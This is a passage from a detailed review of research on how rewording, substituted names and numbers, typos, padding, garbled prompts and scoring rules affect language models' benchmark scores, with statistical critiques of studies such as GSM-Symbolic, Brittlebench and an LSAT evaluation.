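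How common the question was mattered less than how common the answer was. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of ordinary sentences in a cipher and 11% of improbable ones. Much of the effect seems to come from a preference for writing probable text. If GPT-4's abilities depended mainly on recognising words in the prompt, the question should matter most.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks, but did better on the common versions when the items were harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", it was better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.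 It formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens to reason about the second letters, so tasks can differ in difficulty even when accuracy is equal. Since o1-preview and GPT-4 are different models, these results don't show that GPT-4 already had the missing abilities.

### New names and numbers in school mathematics

The best-known test with changed names and numbers uses GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems used in the tokenization experiments. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 variants of each. They tested 25 models on the variants, with eight worked examples in each prompt.

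Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the variants. The size of the drop varied and was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. This counts somewhat against the lexical version, because a new name leaves a problem's difficulty unchanged and is therefore the purer test of whether the words matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some of the original questions had been in the models' training data. They also hypothesised that current models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead copy steps from their training data.

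They were also struck by how much the scores varied. They arranged the variants in 50 sets, each with one version of each of the 100 questions, and the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But chance can produce differences of this size. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, independently of the others, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically differ by about 18. The range is narrower if the model always solves some templates and always fails others. *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, a blog post that uses these results as its example, argues that researchers need such statistics most in areas where terms like "reasoning" have no agreed definition.

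Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models. If a question is hard for a model, the model will tend to fail many of the question's 50 variants, so the variants are not independent evidence. Their statistical model therefore gave each template its own level of difficulty, and they estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates 2,000 times. The change in accuracy was significant for 8 of the 20 models, before any correction for testing 20 at once. The other 12 may still have lost some accuracy, since 100 templates may be too few to detect a small loss.

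The new numbers were also larger than the old ones, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them similar. Długosz and colleagues measured the difference by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. A question with 8 and 20 scores about 2.2, and one with 80 and 200 scores about 4.2. Once they allowed for this difference, the loss was no longer significant in four of the eight models. The loss in these four apparently came from harder arithmetic rather than unfamiliar text.

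They then changed the worked examples in the prompt to see what lay behind the losses:

- Phi-2 still did worse on the variants when the example solutions were reworded, but not when it could write a short program and leave the arithmetic to a computer. This also suggests a weakness in arithmetic.
- Gemma 2B stopped doing worse when the examples began with a list of the given quantities, so it may have had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what.
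- Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B did worse on the variants only with the original format of the examples. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for these two except patterns learned from training data.

These explanations are inferences from scores, and all the models are older and have fewer than 30 billion parameters. Still, a single explanation for all the losses now seems unlikely.

### Irrelevant clauses and newer models

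Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a clause that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer, and performance fell by up to 65%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a rerun with the same version of GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 questions. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and accepted only 117 as irrelevant. On those 117 questions, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be due to chance.

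The post concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models. But GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and it also lost almost nothing on the 117 questions. The difference therefore comes mainly from the choice of clauses. Many of the rejected clauses might reasonably change the answer. In one, a later review counted three of a player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which plausibly lowers the total.

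However, the test could miss a modest loss, because with 117 questions and accuracy around 95%, the standard error is about 2 points. As a language model, GPT-5.5 may also have rejected the clauses that language models tend to misread. For example, it rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which a careful reader would normally ignore when working out today's price. A second, more lenient check kept 36% of the clauses, and the losses were still not significant.

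This rerun tested the effect of added clauses, not of new names and numbers. The post describes the underlying questions as too easy for current models, so changing the names and numbers is unlikely to lower their scores much. Familiar puzzles can still mislead newer models when the rewording changes the correct answer, as in the golden sheep version of the Monty Hall problem.

### Rephrasing as a check for memorised questions

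Mirzadeh and colleagues' suspicion about training data applies to any public benchmark. A model may have seen the questions and answers in training, a problem known as contamination. Rephrasing the questions is a simple check, because a model that relies on remembering their text should do worse when the text changes, while one that can work out the answers should do about as well as before.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, applied this check to about 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional subjects. GPT-4o rewrote each question twice, once as a paraphrase in entirely different words and once as an indirect version that described important people or things instead of naming them. Average accuracy across six models fell from 0.615 on the originals to 0.564 on the paraphrases and 0.545 on the indirect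 versions. For Qwen3-235B, the strongest of the six, accuracy fell from 0.833 to 0.698 and 0.688.

DeepSeek-R1's score on the originals looks wrong. It is a capable reasoning model but scored only 0.292, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Reddy and Karmakar explain this as "distributed memorization", meaning the model stored the ideas in the questions but not their exact words. They base this on two further tests with 513 questions. In one, models had to reconstruct a hidden wrong option, and DeepSeek-R1 got at least half of the words right 76.6% of the time but never reproduced the option exactly. In the other, models had to fill in one missing word of the question. DeepSeek-R1 never succeeded, while the other five models did 50% to 62% of the time.

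A model that knows the ideas in a question should guess at least a few missing words from context, so a score of zero suggests a fault in the scoring. The scoring program may have compared the expected answer with DeepSeek-R1's whole output, including its written reasoning. It would then never find an exact match, but it would often find half of the expected words. It might also pick out the wrong letter in multiple-choice questions. This is a conjecture, because the paper doesn't explain how the program extracted answers, but it accounts for all the strange scores. With DeepSeek-R1 excluded, average accuracy still falls from 0.680 to 0.610 and 0.602, so the main result doesn't depend on that model.

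The main result also has problems. It gives the average score on the original questions as 0.615, but the same paper's breakdown by subject gives 0.660. Nearly all the scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 96, but the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the original questions fit a total of 102. These two models may therefore have answered a different set of originals, which could explain why GPT-4o appears to gain 9 points from paraphrasing.

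It is also unclear whether memory caused the falls. Reddy and Karmakar report no check that the new versions kept their meaning, and in law a small change of wording can change the answer. The indirect versions add a step, since the model must first work out who or what the question describes. The pattern across subjects does little to settle this, because Reddy and Karmakar found the most questions with matching text online in science and mathematics, but the largest falls, about 20 points each, in law and ethics.

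Even a well-made check of this kind has limits. A model that has learned the content of a question and its answer, rather than the exact words, may pass without being able to solve similar questions. A model that remembers a text may also be able to work out the answer without relying on that memory.

### From token bias to "no genuine reasoning"

Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models are not yet genuine reasoners, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest much the same. This conclusion depends on the assumption that a genuine reasoner makes only random slips, which are equally likely in both versions of a problem, so a model that errs more often on one version must be relying on superficial patterns.

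But a reasoner may make more mistakes on one version for other reasons. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder, as Długosz and colleagues found, and a tempting option makes mistakes more likely even for someone who knows the rule. McNemar's test can detect a change in accuracy but cannot identify its cause.

People would fail the same standard. Tversky and Kahneman devised the Linda problem because people tend to choose the wrong option, and the syllogism about roses comes from Kahneman's work on human errors. The content of a problem affects how well people reason, but that doesn't mean they can't reason. Models may fail for a different reason, because they have read the problems before, but accuracy would fall in either case, so establishing this takes evidence about the cause.

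The size of the drop also matters, because the lexical version predicts a fall to the level of guessing. In the earlier example with 500 pairs, if the model solved 400 of the original problems and lost 60 of those when the words changed, it still solved 340 of them, or 85%. A few results do come close to guessing, such as GPT-4's 2% on ciphers with a shift of 2 and its 0% on block-stacking problems with unrelated words. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, though, and the cipher result involves a change of task. The 2024 studies mostly found partial losses, which differed between models and often shrank or disappeared when the prompt included better examples.

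## Rewording or disturbing the same question

Besides swapping names and numbers, researchers have changed the layout of prompts, rewritten whole questions, added typos and replaced ordinary requests with text that people can't read. Some of these changes replace far more of the words than a new name or number does, so they test the lexical version of the hypothesis more broadly.

### Layout and instructions in earlier models

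The smallest of these changes affect only the layout. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the wording of each prompt and varied its capital letters, spacing, numbering and punctuation. The label "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE:". For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten plausible layouts at random and measured the difference in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for the 2023 model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning.

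Badly formatted replies can't explain these differences, because the model didn't have to write anything in the main experiments. Sclar and colleagues marked it correct if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the other permitted answers. Missing words can't explain the differences either, because the words stayed the same.

Which model scored higher sometimes depended on the layout. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one layout, the other led by at least 2 points under a different layout about 14% of the time. A layout that worked well for one model often worked badly for another, so clarity alone does not explain why some layouts worked better.

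Another early experiment varied the instruction. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another, and wrote five kinds of template for the question:

- instructive ones, such as "Can we infer that" followed by the second sentence
- moderately misleading ones, which asked about a related matter, such as whether the second sentence paraphrases the first
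- extremely misleading ones, which asked, for instance, whether the text was sports news
- irrelevant ones, including a remark about how long to boil bonito flakes
- empty ones, with just the two sentences.

The study fine-tuned most of the models on 4 to 256 examples written in the chosen template, but gave GPT-3, the largest, its examples in the prompt. With examples, every model did about as well with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. Results for the two kinds of misleading template were mixed, and each model did significantly worse with at least one of them than with instructive templates. The models did much worse overall with empty templates.

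The examples probably account for much of this. They already show a model what to do, so the instruction adds little. Without examples, only the instruction-tuned T0 models did much better than chance. T0++, the one trained on the most datasets, was the only model whose scores differed significantly across all the kinds of template. Even T0++ did surprisingly well with some of the misleading templates.

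Stable scores across different wordings are therefore not always a good sign. A question about sports news sets a different task, and a model that answered that question would stop judging whether one sentence follows from the other. By Harding and Sharadin's test, an answer should change when a detail that matters to the task changes. An evaluation that checked only whether scores stay the same after rewording would give a perfect result to a model that ignored its instructions.

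### Prompts that look like nonsense

Models can also respond sensibly to prompts that people can't read. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 ordinary requests, such as "Name two ways to aerate soil", and collected 100 replies to each from Vicuna-7B. A program then searched for a different prompt that would make the same replies as likely as possible. In the most effective procedure, it started from GPT-4's guess at the original request and replaced one token at a time, using Vicuna's gradients to estimate which replacements would help. For the soil request, it found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno".

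To compare a new prompt $p$ with the original $p^*$, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where $d$ is a reply drawn from the model's responses to the original:

$$D(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\bigl[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\bigr]$$

The divergence is zero if both prompts give every reply the same probability. It was 3.7 for the garbled soil prompt and 19.4 for GPT-4's guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" The program searched directly for a low divergence, whereas GPT-4 had to guess the request from the replies and left out the instruction to name two ways. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model follows gibberish better than English.

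Many of the garbled prompts also worked on other models. GPT-4 rated the replies on a three-point scale. Gemini Pro received the top rating for 75 of the 100 prompts, slightly more than the 71 for Vicuna-7B, the model the program had designed the prompts for. GPT-4 itself received the top rating for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models could recover specific facts from garbled text, since a good reply to a garbled request might need only the general topic. They searched for garbled versions of short texts that two models could translate back into the original, and then asked ordinary questions about them. Some texts described companies and other things that don't exist, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Others came from 100 easy GSM8K problems. The table shows the average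 accuracy of five models not used in the search.

| Version of the text | Invented facts | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Words shuffled, exclamation marks added | 54% | 27% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |

These texts contain more ordinary language than they seem to. The soil prompt keeps "aerate soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two". A garbled problem about starfish keeps its numbers and the words "starfish" and "collected". Duan and colleagues conclude that models filter out the irrelevant tokens and work out the meaning from the rest.

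Models evidently don't need fluent or familiar phrasing to use an ability. But the results barely test the lexical version, because the words that matter to the task mostly survive. The results with shuffled texts show that these words are not enough by themselves. Shuffling keeps them all but obscures which number belongs to what, and accuracy in mathematics was only half of what it was with the garbled texts.

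A model may also process two prompts differently and still give similar replies. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites earlier work in which machine-made prompts and comparable natural text often followed different paths of activity through a model's layers.

### What counts as the same question

Experiments on rewording need a rule for deciding when two questions mean the same thing. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as units of language that have the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" are paraphrases with no word in common. Removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the meaning, though every other word stays the same.

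Other cases depend on the context. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" may describe the same animal, but the first also gives the breed, which could change the answer to a question about the right dose of a medicine.

Wahle argues that a yes-or-no judgement of whether two texts are paraphrases doesn't show which linguistic changes preserve meaning, and proposes sorting paraphrases by type. A lexical paraphrase replaces words, while a syntactic one rearranges the sentence. When models trained on these types reformulated instructions, average performance rose by 6.4% in writing titles, 6.0% in completing text and 6.3% in summarising. Rewording can therefore improve performance as well as reduce it, as the graded version predicts.

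### Typos, padding and paraphrases

The broadest of these experiments is Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*. They use a practical standard for preserving meaning, under which the correct answer must stay the same and the information needed to reach it must remain. They applied 15 kinds of edit to existing benchmarks, in four groups:

- **Word-level edits** add typos, delete common words such as "of", split words, merge words, put spaces around punctuation or insert runs of spaces.
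- **Padding** puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Added context** consists of a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrases** replace words, rearrange sentences or rewrite the question freely. GPT-4o wrote them.

Some edits were severe. In the standard setting, each word had a 50% chance of a typo, which produces far more typos than most people make. Even so, the questions usually remained answerable. GPT-5 checked 2,400 examples of the four riskiest edits and judged that five had lost crucial information, for instance because an edit had broken up the phrase "greater than". Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with 94% of GPT-5's judgments.

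Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering academic subjects (MMLU), school science (ARC), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), mathematics (MathQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and logic (LogiQA). They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. For prompts without worked examples, the table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the most harmful edit in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

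| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

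Comparing the worst drop in each group slightly exaggerates the harm of word-level edits relative to paraphrases, because the worst of six edits will usually look worse than the worst of three. Claude's 6.49-point drop came from runs of spaces, while typos lowered its score by 4.28 points. Averages over every edit in each group still show a large difference for Claude, which lost 3.2 points to word-level edits and 0.1 to paraphrases, but little difference for GPT-5, which lost 5.5 and 5.0.

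GPT-5 lost at least 3.5 points under all 12 edits other than padding. It lost 3.68 points even from spaces around punctuation, while Claude lost 0.19 and no open model lost more than 1.1. A loss this uniform might have a cause other than the edits, such as a difference between batches of runs, but this is hard to check because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once. GPT-5's loss from paraphrases also varied widely between benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 12.35 points.

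The paraphrase results for the other seven models are strong evidence against the lexical version as a general rule. None lost more than 1.2 points, and both Llama 3.1 models did better on all three kinds of paraphrase than on the original questions. However, a paraphrase can change most of a question and still keep its technical terms. Romanou and colleagues also point out that a language model may standardise the language when paraphrasing a question, which could make it easier for other models. Paraphrases written by people might lower scores more.

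Padding lowered the scores of several open models more than any other change, although it changes no words. Adding quotation marks at each end of the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.5% to 21.9%. When prompts included worked examples, the same change lowered it from 33.1% to 10.7%, far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. A score that low suggests that many replies contained no answer the scoring program could read, so at least part of the drop may not reflect a lack of knowledge.

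The largest losses occurred on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Word-level edits reduced the score of Qwen3-32B from 37.2% to 0.9% and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models often copied the damaged spelling into their programs, for example writing "numbe r" for the variable "number", and such a program can't run even if its logic is correct. The losses are therefore not clear evidence for the lexical version, although it predicts a collapse like this.

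On GSM8K, padding reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 53.8% to 49.2%. Added context raised Llama's score to 65.6%. Both starting scores were surprisingly low, below that of the much smaller OLMo-2-7B in the tokenization experiments, so the set-up may have missed correct answers even before any edit.

A single edit also changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This includes cases where two neighbouring models swapped places, which lowers the correlation between the original and new rankings only from 1 to 0.94. Without worked examples, the average correlation ranged from 0.63 for line breaks to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. Paraphrases gave 0.84 to 0.89, so adding line breaks changed the order of the models more than rewording did.

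Written-out reasoning helped only a little. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on questions with typos, deleted words and runs of spaces, both with and without a request to reason first. Accuracy fell by 2.79 points without reasoning (92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (93.02% to 90.64%). Even this small benefit may reflect Claude making fewer mistakes to begin with when it reasoned, since the edits increased the number of errors by about a third in both conditions.

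### Separating difficult questions from sensitive ones

Changes that cancel out don't show up in average losses or in McNemar's test. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variation in a model's results by source. Part of it comes from the questions, because some are consistently easier than others, and the rest comes from the prompts, because a model may answer the same question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another.

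Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p_i$ be the share of wordings in which the model answers item $i$ correctly. If every item has the same number of wordings, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{item part}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\bigl[p_i(1 - p_i)\bigr]}_{\text{prompt part}}$$

Suppose a test has two items with four wordings each. The model answers the first item correctly in all four wordings and the second in two of them, so $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0.5$, with a mean of 0.75. Each value is 0.25 away from the mean, so the item part is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. The prompt part is the average of 0 for the first item and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for the second, which is 0.125. The two parts add up to 0.1875, which equals the variance across all eight answers, $0.75 \times 0.25$. The prompt part is two thirds of this total,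 and Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score.

When each prompt runs only once, the split can attribute random variation to the prompts. If the wording makes no difference and the model has a 50% chance of solving the second item on any run, the most likely result is still two correct answers out of four, and the calculation would still assign 0.125 to the prompts.

A full calculation needs a third part, the variance between repeated runs of the same prompt. If $s_{iw}$ is the probability of a correct answer to item $i$ in wording $w$, this variance is $s_{iw}(1 - s_{iw})$. With only one run per prompt, it inflates the prompt part. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their prompt part as an upper limit. They also reduced the problem by making the output as predictable as they could, for instance by setting Claude's temperature to zero (temperature controls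 how randomly a model picks each token).

By this measure, prompts accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. Prompts accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, but differences between items accounted for more of it on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now have similar knowledge of the material in MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in how robust they are to wording.

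Guessing is another possible explanation, especially for GPQA, whose questions are hard. When a model doesn't know the answer, a slight change to the prompt can easily change its guess. If it guessed on every question, nearly all of the variance would fall into the prompt part, even though no wording would bring out any knowledge. A high brittleness score can therefore mean either that a model has an ability but uses it unreliably, or that it lacks the ability.

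### Instruction styles on a law school test

An experiment with reasoning models had very different results. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight of them on the Law School Admission Test, an American multiple-choice exam in logical reasoning and reading comprehension. The main comparison used 1,037 questions and three styles of instruction. The first only asked for the answer, the second described the model as an expert instructor and prescribed a method for eliminating wrong options, and the third told the model to reply with a single letter.

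| Model | Simple question | Expert and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |

None of the eight models showed a significant overall difference between the three styles. Noisy data can hide a real difference, though, so Ku added equivalence tests. These assume that the true difference is at least 2 points and reject that assumption only if the data are precise enough to rule it out. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine tests. The two smallest models passed none, because their results varied too much.

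The differences between styles were smaller than the difference between two runs of GPT-5. Its first answers in a separate experiment with repeated samples scored 97.3%, 1.5 points below its score in the main comparison.

A model can keep nearly the same accuracy while many of its answers change. When Ku shuffled the answer options, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, one of the small models, got 150 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 158 right that it had previously got wrong. The result changed on 30% of the questions, but accuracy rose by less than a point. Much of this was probably chance, since the model gave the same answer in all five runs of an identical prompt on only 35% of the questions. With one run per prompt, the variance split would have counted all of these changes as effects of the reordering.

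GPT-5 lost several points under most edits in Brittlebench but almost none on the law test, possibly because it used its full reasoning mode there. Reasoning did raise its accuracy on the law test, which was 95.5% with reasoning switched off. But Ku compared the instruction styles only with reasoning switched on, so we can't tell from the experiment whether reasoning also made the model less sensitive to them. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that reasoning gives only slight protection, at least against typos and similar damage.

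The two experiments also changed different parts of the prompt. Ku changed the instructions and left each question intact. Damaging a question makes the problem harder to read, while most models need little instruction to answer a multiple-choice question. The Brittlebench edit closest to Ku's is the added persona, which lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and the Qwen3 models by less than a point each. The two experiments agree fairly well for these models, but the persona lowered GPT-5's score by 4.0 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 14.8.

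Scores near 100% can also hide an effect. In Brittlebench, the persona reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 73.97% to 69.96%, which lowers the odds of a correct answer by about 18%. The same reduction in odds would take a model from 98.8% to 98.5%. The law test therefore can't rule out an effect of this strength, because a drop of about 0.3 points is well within its 2-point margin. But the high ceiling doesn't explain everything, because the two smallest models scored far below it and their average accuracy also hardly depended on the instruction style.

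This distinction matters little to someone who only wants correct answers to such questions, because GPT-5 will be right nearly every time in any of the three styles. The law test bears on the token-bound hypothesis by showing that strong reasoning models don't need a special instruction to display this ability. It doesn't show how well they would do if the questions themselves were reworded.

### Missing words or missing information

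When people reword their own prompts, they often also change the information in them. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separated the two using 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. Each student saw a few examples of what a function should return and described the function in words. A model then wrote the code, and the student could revise the description if the code failed.

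In one problem, the function had to calculate a grocery bill with sales tax. A student correctly explained how to multiply prices by quantities, add the results and apply the tax, but the code failed. For groceries costing 14.43 and a tax of 7%, the exact result is 15.4401, but the expected answer was 15.44. The code passed once the student added that the result should have two decimal places. Rewording the first description would not have helped, because it left out rounding.

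To test the effect of vocabulary, Lucchetti and colleagues replaced the terms for common programming concepts in 953 of the prompts with alternatives that students used, such as "whole number" for "integer". They tried 65 substitutions on GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models, sampling 200 programs for each problem to limit the influence of chance.

Most substitutions had little or no effect. Replacing students' unconventional terms with standard ones produced no reliable improvement, although students and teachers had blamed poor vocabulary for the failures. Some unconventional terms lowered the success rate, but several of these changed the task. In programming, a "set" is a different structure from a "list", and printing a result is different from returning it. Other effects are harder to explain this way, such as the smallest model's lower success rate when a string of text was called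 a "word" or a "phrase".

The weak effects of these substitutions are more direct evidence against the lexical version than the paraphrase results are, because the experiment targeted the technical terms themselves.

Missing information had a much larger effect. For each problem, experienced teachers listed the facts a description needed, such as the structure of the input and the rule for rounding. The original model, code-davinci-002, succeeded with 90% of the students' final prompts that contained every item on the list and with 29% of those that lacked at least one. The rates were 86% and 46% for GPT-4o, and 57% and 16% for Llama 3.1 70B.

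Unlike the substitutions, this comparison is observational. Students may have left out more on harder problems, which the models would have failed more often anyway. But the students' revisions support the same conclusion. Some students got stuck in loops where new prompts kept producing the same wrong results. After 90% of the edits in these loops, the prompt still lacked necessary information, and about two thirds of the edits only reworded or adjusted the detail of what was already there.

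A few prompts failed although they contained everything on the list. In one, a student asked for the total mass of the planets in a dictionary and wrote "If the key is a planet". The function's input was also called "planets", and the model checked whether each key was in that input, which is always true. The student's wording allowed this second reading. Such a failure depends on the wording, but it doesn't show that the ability to write the code does, because the model wrote working code for the reading it had apparently followed.

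## When the scoring rule depends on the wording

The experiments described so far report scores, and a score depends on the marking as well as on the model. To separate the two, let $s$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly with a given wording. Let $m$ be the share of these correct answers that the program marks as correct, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it marks as correct by mistake. The reported score is

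$$r = s\,m + (1 - s)\,f$$

If a model answers 90% of the questions correctly and the program never credits a wrong answer, the reported score is 90% when $m = 1$. If a new wording changes the format of the replies and lowers $m$ to 0.8, the score falls to 72%, although the model is just as able as before.

### From output to mark

One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The correct option is A, "via protein transporters called GLUT4", and option B is "only in the presence of insulin". Suppose a model would reply, "The cell takes it up through GLUT4 transporters." A person would mark this correct, but a program might not. (The probabilities below are invented.)

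Many scoring programs ignore the model's reply and compare the probabilities of the four answer letters as the next token. Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 90%, A 4%, B 2%, and C and D 1% each. The program marks the answer correct because A is the most probable letter, although the model would rarely write it. If another layout gave A 2% and B 3%, the program would mark the answer wrong, even if the model would still write the same sentence about GLUT4.

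Other programs compare the probabilities of the full answers, including their text. They add up the logarithms of the token probabilities, which tends to favour short answers because every extra token lowers the total. Suppose the correct answer, A, has 12 tokens with an average log probability of −0.5, and answer B has 7 tokens with an average of −0.8. The totals are −6.0 and −5.6, so the program picks B and the model gets no credit. If the program divided each total by the number of tokens, it would pick A.

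A program can also search the model's written reply for a pattern, such as a letter followed by a full stop. The reply about GLUT4 contains no option letter, so this program would mark it wrong. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a comparison of small models in mathematics, uses looser patterns when the main one fails. It records any remaining extraction failures separately but still counts them as incorrect.

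Such failures can be rare. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports on 345,600 replies to a multilingual version of MMLU. The main patterns found an answer option in 94.1% of the replies, and a looser pattern found one in another 4.3%, leaving 1.5% without a readable answer. No model had more than 4.2% unreadable replies, which is too few to explain a large drop in scores on that test.

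Finally, another language model can grade the reply. This grading model usually receives the question, the correct answer and the reply, and checks whether the reply matches the correct answer. It would probably accept the sentence about GLUT4.

### Three scores for the same model

In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on a public MMLU ranking than in the paper that introduced them. Hugging Face, the company that ran the ranking, compared three scoring programs. The original MMLU program compared letters, Stanford's HELM required the model to write the correct letter, and the Harness, from the research lab EleutherAI, compared full answers. The table shows some of the results from Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

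| Model | Original (compares letters) | HELM (written letter) | Harness (compares full answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower when the program compared full answers, and fell behind Falcon-40B. The weakest models barely beat guessing when they had to choose a letter, but did better under this rule. They may have had some ability to recognise the right text without being able to match it to its letter.

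The prompts also differed slightly, for instance in whether they named the subject. A user in the discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* blamed a tokenization fault in the Harness, and wrote that a later version would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average. EleutherAI's program was later changed to match the original. Even so, Stanford CRFM complained in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) that developers were still reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts, which made the scores hard to compare.

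### Grading answers for their meaning

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested four open instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral), as well as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of their benchmarks were multiple-choice science tests. The others required written answers to mathematics problems (MATH), short factual questions (SimpleQA) and questions about stories (NarrativeQA).

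Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates. In the multiple-choice tests, the templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format, but not the question. Some numbered the options from 1 to 4, and in one, the model was asked to reply "I have chosen option [choice]".

Hua and colleagues first scored the models by conventional rules. They compared the probabilities of the options in the multiple-choice tests, counted shared words in NarrativeQA and checked for mathematical equivalence in MATH. Counting shared words gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the expected answer is "50 years". The researchers then had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade written replies by meaning.

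On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a grading model scored the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The lowest conventional score is equal to guessing, which would be expected if the rule compared answers that the template did not make likely as the model's next words.

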